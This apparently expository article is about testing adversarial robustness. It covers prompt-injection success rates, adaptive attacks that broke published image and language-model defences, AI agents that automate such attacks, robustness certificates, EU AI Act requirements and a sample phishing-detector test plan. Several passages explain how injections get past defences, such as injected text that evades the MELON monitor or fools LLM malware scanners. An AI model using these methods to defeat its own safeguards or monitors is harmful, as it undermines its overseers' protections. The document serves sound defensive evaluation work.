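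The main reason is probably that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 49% of the scenarios, made up of 98% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. In the extreme case, the attack always works in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, so retrying doesn't help. As long as each scenario has a fixed chance per attempt, differences between scenarios can only lower the average below the formula's result.

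Attempts can also be too similar. An agent that ignores one request to forward a file will probably ignore the same request in slightly different words. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. Poor feedback and blocked accounts can limit this improvement, as they do for spammers.

Attackers can also send one message to many people. If 10,000 agents read an email that has a 2% chance of hijacking each of them, the expected number of hijacked agents is 200, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Independence affects only how far the actual number is likely to be from 200. If all the agents use the same model in the same way, they may nearly all resist or nearly all fail.

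### Text aimed at a model that screens content

Some scanners use a language model to judge whether a program is malicious, and some websites use one to judge whether a post breaks their rules. The author of the program or post can then include text meant for that model. In a program, this can be a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code, so the malware still works as before. If the comment only makes the file look more like harmless software, this is ordinary evasion, like the *Rocket League* strings that got malware past Cylance's scanner. If it contains an instruction to give a particular verdict, the attack is also a prompt injection, which is a behavioural method used here for evasion.

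This case is easier to test than most behavioural attacks because each script has a correct label. Suppose a scanner flags 180 of 200 malicious scripts. After the tester adds a misleading comment to each of the 180, the scanner passes 45 of them, a success rate of 25%. The tester should also try a neutral comment of the same length on the same 180 scripts. If 9 of them pass, 5 of the 25 percentage points may be unrelated to what the misleading comment says.

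The model may also reply without giving a verdict. The result then depends on the software around it, which might block any file without a verdict or let it through. Testing the model alone would not show which happens. For posts, the added text must also be hidden from readers or look natural, or human moderators may notice it.

### Grading errors and repeated attacks

Language models also grade many agent tests, and a successful injection might take over the grader as well as the agent, so Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary program code for their checks. Code can be wrong too, and CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's test cases. A check can also be too strict. One AgentDojo attack asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It counts as successful only if the agent does both, although leaking the details alone would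 harm the user. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o was therefore 0%, even though the agent often did one of the two.

Small grading errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works on 0.2% of attempts and the grader wrongly counts 0.5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 0.7%, and roughly five out of seven recorded successes are false. If these errors are independent, 15 attempts have a 7% chance of producing at least one false success, which is more than three times the rate reported for Opus 5. Testers can catch these errors by reading every recorded success, since there will be few. Finding successes the grader missed takes more work, because testers have to read a sample of the recorded failures.

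The number of attacks in a test can also be misleading. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. In the worst case, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups tested.

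The researchers think this is at least partly because the tools kept reusing the same few tricks. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Repetition can also distort a test. If 950 of 1,000 attacks are versions of one trick, the attack success rate against a model that resists it will be at most 5%, even if the other 50 all work.

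Fixed sets also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and the IPI benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated. A published set can also make some models look safer than they are. The organisers of the indirect-injection competition released 95 attacks that had worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models. If someone tested those closed models with only this set, every attack would probably fail, although the competition had found working attacks on all of them. Gray Swan keeps the items in its own benchmarks private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check how varied the attacks are.

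## When does surviving a test show that a defence works?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because a different attack might have succeeded. Surviving strong attacks is therefore better evidence than surviving weak ones, and many published defences looked good mainly because their tests used weak attacks.

### Three ways to flatter a defence

Suppose the toy spam filter's operator adds a defence that rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before computing the score. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.1 no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes the message. In a test with PGD, the filter would block the message (1, 1, 0) at any budget.

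An attacker who knows about the rounding can still use the old gradient, (2, 1, −1.5), to choose a direction, and it shows that raising *c* lowers the score. If each step adds 0.4, *c* goes through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which the filter rounds to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The score falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to −1, and the message passes on the fourth step. Rounding helps a little, since *c* now has to reach 1.5 instead of 1.33, but the PGD test made it look unbeatable.

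The number of steps matters too. A tester who stopped this better attack after three steps would also have reported that the defence worked.

A defence may also survive a test because the attack was not designed with it in mind. Suppose the operator drops the rounding and blocks every message with three or more office words. An attacker who adds three words to be safe gets caught, while one who knows the rule adds two and gets through. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

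### Gradient masking

The rounding defence is another case of gradient masking, which also made PGD fail on the filter with its weights multiplied by 100. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. It identifies three causes and a way around each.

Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker runs the whole defence to get the model's answer, but replaces this step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can return the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

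Other defences use randomness, so the gradient differs each time the model runs. Expectation over transformation, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle, handles this by averaging the gradient over many runs. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had said that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, was computationally impossible. Averaging over those choices cut the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

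Defences in a third group run a network repeatedly to clean up the image, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it passes back through the repetitions. PixelDefend, a defence of this type, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. BPDA, which avoids calculating the gradient through every repetition, reduced that to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of these defences claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that defeated six of them completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.

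The paper also lists five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack beats a many-step attack, although the second could have taken the same step.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed, although it could replace every image with the same picture.
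- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The PGD test of the rounding filter would fail at least two of these checks, because PGD doesn't succeed at any budget and random guessing would soon find an input that gets past the filter. The CIFAR-10 model failed the second check because Square Attack lowered its accuracy more than either version of PGD did. Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence works, since Athalye and colleagues note that the checks may not catch every case of masking.

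### Taking one defence apart

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six tenths. The designers combined this with adversarial training, using an attack they had built for such codes, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' evaluation amounts to six steps:

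1. **Reproduce the claim.** They ran the designers' own attack and also got 80%.
2. **Look for a contradiction.** The original results contained one. Adversarial examples made for another model lowered accuracy to 67%, so a black-box attack had beaten the white-box one.
3. **Find the cause.** The code changes only when a pixel crosses a tenth, so small changes to the pixel produce no gradient.
4. **Replace the faulty part.** For a pixel value *x* and level *k* out of *l*, they used the ramp min(max(*x* − *k*/*l*, 0), 1). For 0.66, the first entry is 0.56, the sixth is 0.06 and the seventh is 0. Rounding each entry up gives the original code. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would give all zeros here.) The ramp serves only to calculate the gradient, and the model still receives the real code.
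5. **Run a long attack.** Across their tests they used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as it took for the result to settle.
6. **Compare with something simpler.** The defended model's accuracy fell to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%.

The last comparison shows that the encoding made things worse. The model had trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to withstand a strong one. The designers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding without adversarial training, and the new attack reduced this to zero.

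### Adaptive attacks that weren't adaptive enough

Detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly, were an early target of this kind of testing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all of them, in both white-box and black-box settings, by choosing a suitable loss function for each. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

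Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks. They substantially lowered the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness.

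Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences they tested. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They instead read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, built an attack on that part and revised it after each attempt. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. If a defence had many components, defeating one or two was often enough.

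Another frequent mistake was using a loss function that doesn't measure success. Suppose a message must score below 0 on both a filter and a detector to pass. An attack that minimises the sum of the two scores would select a message scoring (−5, +1), which the detector blocks, over one scoring (−0.5, −0.5), which passes. This would happen even if the search were perfect. Minimising the larger of the two scores solves the problem, because −0.5 is less than +1.

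Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but this doesn't mean that every defence of the period was useless. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, and they accept that some of the techniques might help in another form. They did report on every defence they originally selected, so they didn't leave out any that they failed to break. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth never replied.

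### Twelve defences for language models

Tests of language-model defences later repeated many of these mistakes. Researchers often used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose search with little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences with stronger attacks. It used four approaches: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The first three are automated. They propose texts, score the system's responses and use the most promising texts to produce the next ones. For each defence, the paper's researchers chose the approach they thought most likely to work.

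| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | All cases tested |
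| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

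RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from getting harmful content, and the other defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks.

Knowing how a defence works can make attacks on it much more successful, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text and not from the user. A search for successful injections worked 76% of the time without a description of MELON. When the researchers added a full description, the search soon produced injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising. The agent then misbehaved only in the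 normal run, so MELON found no matching action, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The rates in the table aren't a ranking, because the tests used different tasks and models. The attacks on the detectors also used each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The researchers allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

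On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as solved if at least one participant solved it, so it doesn't measure how often a typical participant would succeed.

Defences published since then more often come with adaptive tests, but the details of those tests still matter. *APEX* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack succeeded against its agent defence on two benchmarks. The researchers also tried an automated attack called AutoDojo on AgentDojo, found that it did little better than the ready-made attacks, and left it out of their adaptive results. Leaving it out was reasonable, since surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a defence works, but they still lack a strong adaptive test on AgentDojo.

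*RATION* (2026) describes attackers who could run an agent up to 200 times per task and learn from each failure. The researchers optimised these attacks against their own defence, then replayed the resulting texts against rival defences, which they note may make the rivals look safer than they are. Another of their attacks, written with knowledge of RATION but never revised, succeeded less often than the benchmark's standard attack. So knowing about a defence doesn't necessarily make an attack strong, and a real attacker could always use the standard one instead. This is a reason to count the best attack for each input, as Athalye and colleagues recommend and AutoAttack does.

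### Can AI systems break defences unaided?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do that analysis. The agent receives the code of an image defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each image, and must return altered images that the defended model gets wrong. A defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse.

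General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages: it gets the model running, makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. Many of the defences therefore survived because their code was awkward to work with, so their survival isn't evidence that they are robust.

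In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher rates:

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on the course exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Newer models would probably do better. The models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much. The benchmark also includes simplified versions of some defences, and breaking one of those doesn't prove that the best version fails.

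*Claudini* (2026) used agents to improve the algorithms that find attacks on language models, rather than to write attacks on one defence. The agents started from a library of more than 30 existing methods and repeatedly changed the code, tested it and studied the results. The best algorithm made the largest version of MetaSecAlign print a word chosen by the attacker in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. An agent had developed the algorithm on other models and for a different task.

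Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, and agents without the library did much worse. The setup also allowed people to step in if an agent got stuck or began to exploit the scoring. The attacks need access to the model's weights, which an attacker on a commercial service wouldn't have. These results suggest that the 2020 claim was too strong, but they don't show that an AI system can break any published defence without help. The designer of a new defence can still run such an agent on it cheaply, as an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of AutoAdvExBench.

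### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer, so it also covers attacks within that budget that nobody has thought of yet.

The toy filter is simple enough to certify by hand. Changing each feature of the message (1, 1, 0) by up to 0.4 can lower its score only to 0.2, so the filter blocks every version within that limit.

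Formal verification tries to do the same for a neural network, whose formula has many branches. A typical unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the allowed changes can make a unit's input either positive or negative, the verifier has to consider both cases, and *n* such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 units, that is more than 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case, verifying a large model still takes too much computation to be feasible.

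A faster method calculates only a range for each unit, but it can underestimate the network's robustness. Suppose two units both output the value of *a*, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0. A verifier that keeps only the ranges doesn't record that the two values are equal, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers these errors can grow until the verifier can't certify a network that is in fact robust.

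Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer the network gives most often. A small change to the input can shift these votes only so far. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives this certificate for normally distributed (Gaussian) noise:

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

*R* is the L2 distance within which the answer can't change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability of the most common answer. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

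The formula comes from the worst case. If an attacker moves the input a distance *d*, the probability of the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In the example, moving the input by 0.3 leaves a probability of at least Φ(0.68), or 75%. Moving it by 0.64 leaves at least 50%, and beyond that another answer could win.

The certified radius is exact when the boundary is flat. If the toy filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature of (1, 1, 0), the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 2.69 = 1.35. The original score of 2 is 1.49 standard deviations above the threshold, so the filter blocks 93% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.49 = 0.74, which is the message's true distance from the boundary. When the boundary is curved, the certified radius is usually shorter than the true distance.

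Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can conclude that *p* is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the test takes a hundred times as much computing but the radius rises only to 1.91.

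Adding more noise can shrink the radius, because noisier images are harder to classify. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if *p* stayed at 0.9, but if *p* fell to 0.6, the radius would shrink to 0.25.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds for one measure of change. For CIFAR-10 images, a certified L2 radius of 0.64 does not cover the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, even though 0.64 is the larger number. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. The certificate covers changing every value by up to about 3/255. For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers changing every colour value by less than half of one brightness level.

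Researchers can design certificates for other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, and uses smoothing against attackers who alter training labels. But each certificate covers only the changes its designers chose. The disguise that adds two office words to (1, 1, 0) is 2 away from the original, outside the certified radius of 0.74, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

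A certificate proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack, which changes an image by more than the certified budget while keeping the change hard for people to see. The altered image then gets its own certificate for the wrong answer, and a system that trusted every certified answer would accept that answer.

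The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the system. If a spam filter never reads text inside attachments, a sender can put the sales pitch there, and a certificate for the classifier won't prevent it. An agent may have a certified detector for injected instructions but read some documents that the detector never checks.

### What zero successes mean

Most defences for language models and agents have no certificate, so the evidence for them is often that many attacks failed. If an attack succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Seeing none therefore puts the success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When no trial succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

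Even an attack success rate just under 1% can be too high if the attacker can retry, since 100 independent attempts would have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 10 attacks repeated 30 times each, and each attack either always works or never does, the tester has only 10 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. If the grader misses half of all successes, the limit for 300 independent trials doubles to about 2%.

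Surviving a few trials is very weak evidence that a defence works. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had language models attack agents built on other models, with 15 contests for each combination of scenario and defending model. If those contests were independent and equally difficult, no successful attacks in 15 would still be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 18%. The paper describes such results only as "no detected success".

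Above all, the limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 105 contests when it attacked the agent that used Claude Opus. Another copy of Opus succeeded in 15 of 105 against the same agent in the same scenarios. The paper therefore restricts its confidence intervals to the "fixed, selected task mixture" that it tested.

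Repeating the same kind of trial doesn't show that a defence will stop new attacks. If a defence stopped the same ready-made attack in all 629 of AgentDojo's original test cases, the upper limit on that attack's success rate would be about 0.5%, even if every case were independent. That limit wouldn't apply to an attack written after the defence came out. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96% when researchers searched for new attacks instead of using ready-made ones.

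## What should a test of a deployed system cover and report?

The EU's AI Act will soon require protection against adversarial examples for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical measures must cover, "where appropriate", inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The Act doesn't specify how to test for such inputs or how many attacks a system must withstand.

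### Robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

The EU AI Act divides what machine-learning researchers call robustness into two duties. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the difference as one of intention. For a phishing detector that judges screenshots of web pages, a blank screenshot caused by a slow connection would be a robustness problem, but one caused by a phisher deliberately delaying the page would be a cybersecurity problem. The "adversarial robustness" that RobustBench measures therefore falls mostly under cybersecurity in the Act.

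This division conflicts with the older EU Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyberthreat includes accidents. The conflict matters because a certificate under that act can count as evidence that a system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

The required level of protection is also unclear. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty is somewhat stricter for faults, perhaps because providers have more control over their own systems than over attackers. In both cases, the provider must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave an acceptable level of risk.

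The Act lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy, and some measures can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose 1% of web pages are phishing pages and a detector catches them all. If an attack then gets half of those pages past the detector, the detector's overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

The duties apply to whole systems, while most research tests a model alone. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. They also point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle", the period over which a system must perform "consistently", or "model flaws", which it lists alongside adversarial examples.

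### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

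One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Commission had requested them from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, making it a "harmonised" standard, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

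By late October 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which the Commission cited on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to run its work. It isn't a standard for testing models against attacks.

The standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted public comments on it until 15 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft that does well at this stage skips the final vote and most comments are deferred to the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the final vote, the published text may be close to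 the draft.

The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, on how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it probably leaves the figures to the provider. The introduction also allows providers to replace techniques that aren't reasonably attainable if they justify the alternative in the technical documentation.

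Some of the draft's definitions differ from NIST's. In the draft, an adversarial example must involve a "small perturbation", which NIST's current glossary no longer requires. The draft sets no size limit for model evasion, which can affect "specific input or classes of inputs". A phisher who deletes a large logo could therefore carry out model evasion without producing an adversarial example as the draft defines it. The draft settles one of the questions raised by Nolte and colleagues by defining a model flaw as an exploitable weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation.

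Standards for the other parts of Article 15 are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy project.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026. It aims to inform organisations about these threats and describe how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026). A separate series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023) gives background on existing methods, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* covers formal proofs, and a third part, on statistical methods, was an ISO/IEC draft in February 2026. The stated scopes of these documents cover information and methods, not required scores. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary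 and classifies attacks without setting a standard for withstanding them. Providers therefore currently have to choose and justify their own pass mark.

### A test plan for a phishing detector

Suppose a company uses a detector to check every web page its staff open. The detector blocks pages with high scores, lets through pages with low scores and keeps the rest blocked until a human analyst decides whether to allow them. The detector probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but prEN 18282 can also apply to systems outside that category. The figures in this example are invented.

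The phisher's goal is to get staff access to a page that steals passwords, either because the detector passes the page or because an analyst releases it. The testers count either outcome as a success if it happens within 24 hours. They first have to check whether staff can open uncertain pages while waiting for the analyst's decision, because if so, every uncertain page would count as a success.

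The testers first measure the detector's performance on unaltered pages that are newer than its training data. Each phishing page comes from a different campaign, so one heavily copied page can't dominate the result.

| Pages | Blocked | Sent to analysts | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 phishing pages | 860 | 100 | 40 |
| 10,000 legitimate pages | 20 | 180 | 9,800 |

The analysts catch 80 of the 100 uncertain phishing pages, so the system stops 94% of phishing. They also wrongly block 5 of the 180 legitimate pages, which brings false alarms to 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%.

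**Access.** The plan includes three attackers with different levels of access. The first gets no feedback before submitting a finished page. The second can send the detector 50 versions of each page and see only whether each one opens. The limit is 50 because the service closes an account after 50 blocked pages. The third has the model, its thresholds and a full description of its defences, which gives a worst case.

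**Allowed changes.** Attackers may freely change the wording, layout, images and code, as long as the page still works. A script types a dummy password into each finished page and checks that the password reaches the testers' server. Five users of the real site who don't know the purpose of the test then look at the page, and at least three must take it for genuine. A page that fails either check counts as a failed attack. The size of a change is limited only for attacks that add faint noise to a logo, which may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The testers keep all the pages on a closed network.

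**Attacks on single pages.** The testers draw 400 pages at random from the 860 that the detector blocked. They use 100 to develop attacks and 300 for the test, and no brand appears in both groups. For the first attack, an experienced tester spends 15 minutes altering each test page by hand, for instance by cropping the logo or hiding the login form behind a button, as the phishers studied by Apruzzese and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues did. The second attack is an automated search that uses the 50 queries. The testers design the third attack for this detector, with full access to it.

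The testers also run a functional attack, as NIST defines the term. They use the 100 development pages, with 50 queries per page, to find a single block of code that a phisher could paste into any page. The code might add a patterned background and make the logo load late. They then add the same code to all 300 test pages. As a control, they copy the test pages to new addresses without changing anything else.

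| Attack | Passed by detector | Sent to analysts | Released by analysts | Successes out of 300 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New address only (control) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 (1%) | 1–3% |
| By hand, no queries | 18 | 60 | 12 | 30 (10%) | 7–14% |
| Search with 50 queries per page | 45 | 75 | 15 | 60 (20%) | 16–25% |
| One change for all pages | 27 | 45 | 9 | 36 (12%) | 9–16% |
| Full access | 120 | 60 | 12 | 132 (44%) | 38–50% |
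| Any of the three attacks without full access | – | – | – | 78 (26%) | 21–31% |

The shared change worked on 19 of the 100 development pages but only 12% of the test pages, so it partly overfitted.

The last row includes every page on which at least one of the three attacks succeeded, since a phisher can use whichever works. Its 26% applies only to pages the detector blocked before the attack. Of the original 1,000 pages, about 224 of the 860 blocked would now get through, in addition to the 60 that got through unaltered. The share of phishing pages the system stops would fall from 94% to about 72%, if the analysts still caught the same 80 pages.

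Suppose the company had decided before the test that an attacker without full access should succeed on no more than 15% of pages with any single attack. The attack by hand stays within this limit, because its whole confidence interval is below 15%, while the search exceeds it, because its whole interval is above. The interval for the shared change includes 15%, so it could be on either side of the limit. With the same success rate on 1,200 pages, its interval would narrow to 10–14%, within the limit.

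### Human review and harm

The testers mix the altered pages into the analysts' normal queue, with management's consent but without telling the analysts which pages are altered. Analysts who knew about the test would probably look more carefully than usual.

A phisher can also overload the analysts. Suppose they can review 500 pages a day and normally receive 380. If the phisher puts up 1,000 pages a day using the search attack, and the detector is uncertain about a quarter of them, the analysts receive another 250. The queue then grows by 130 pages a day. After ten days it holds 1,300 pages, more than two and a half days' work. Legitimate sites in the queue stay blocked until an analyst reviews them. If the company responds by releasing pages automatically after a day, phishing pages get through as well.

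The harm also depends on what happens after a page gets through. If each page collects two passwords before someone reports it, the extra 224 pages yield 448 passwords. If a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, stops nine out of ten attempts to use them, the attacker gets into about 45 accounts.

An attack success rate mainly measures prevention, but Article 15(5) also lists measures to detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The testers should therefore also record whether anyone noticed the 50 similar submissions, how long the company took to block a page after the first report, and how long the same trick kept working on other pages.

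### What to put in the report

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the testers attacked and how hard they tried. For the example, the main entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Detector 4.2, its two thresholds, the dates of its logo list and screenshot software, the analysts' instructions and the dates of the test |
| Threat model | The phisher wants staff to be able to open a working phishing page within 24 hours; three levels of access; any change that passes both checks |
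| Budget | 50 queries and 15 minutes of manual work per page; logo noise up to 8/255; no limit on visible changes |
| Attempts | One final submission per page for each attack; 13,650 queries in the search on the test pages; 75 hours of manual work |
| Denominator | 300 phishing pages that the detector blocked when unaltered |
| Results | Successes for each attack, with confidence intervals and the control |
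| Clean performance | 94% of 1,000 phishing pages stopped; false alarms on 0.25% of 10,000 legitimate pages |
| Not tried | Pages designed for phones, pages in languages other than English, repeated submissions of a finished page, and a live attempt to overload the analysts |

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on the denominator. The search got 45 pages past the detector in 13,650 queries, a success rate of 0.3% per query, but it succeeded on 20% of pages once the analysts' mistakes are included. Both figures are correct, though someone who read only the first might think the detector was almost impossible to evade.

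The report should also give the number of altered pages that evaded the system but failed the checks. If there were many, a phisher with better design skills might succeed more often than the testers did. The confidence intervals don't cover this possibility or untried attacks, and they may be slightly too narrow because several pages imitate the same brand.

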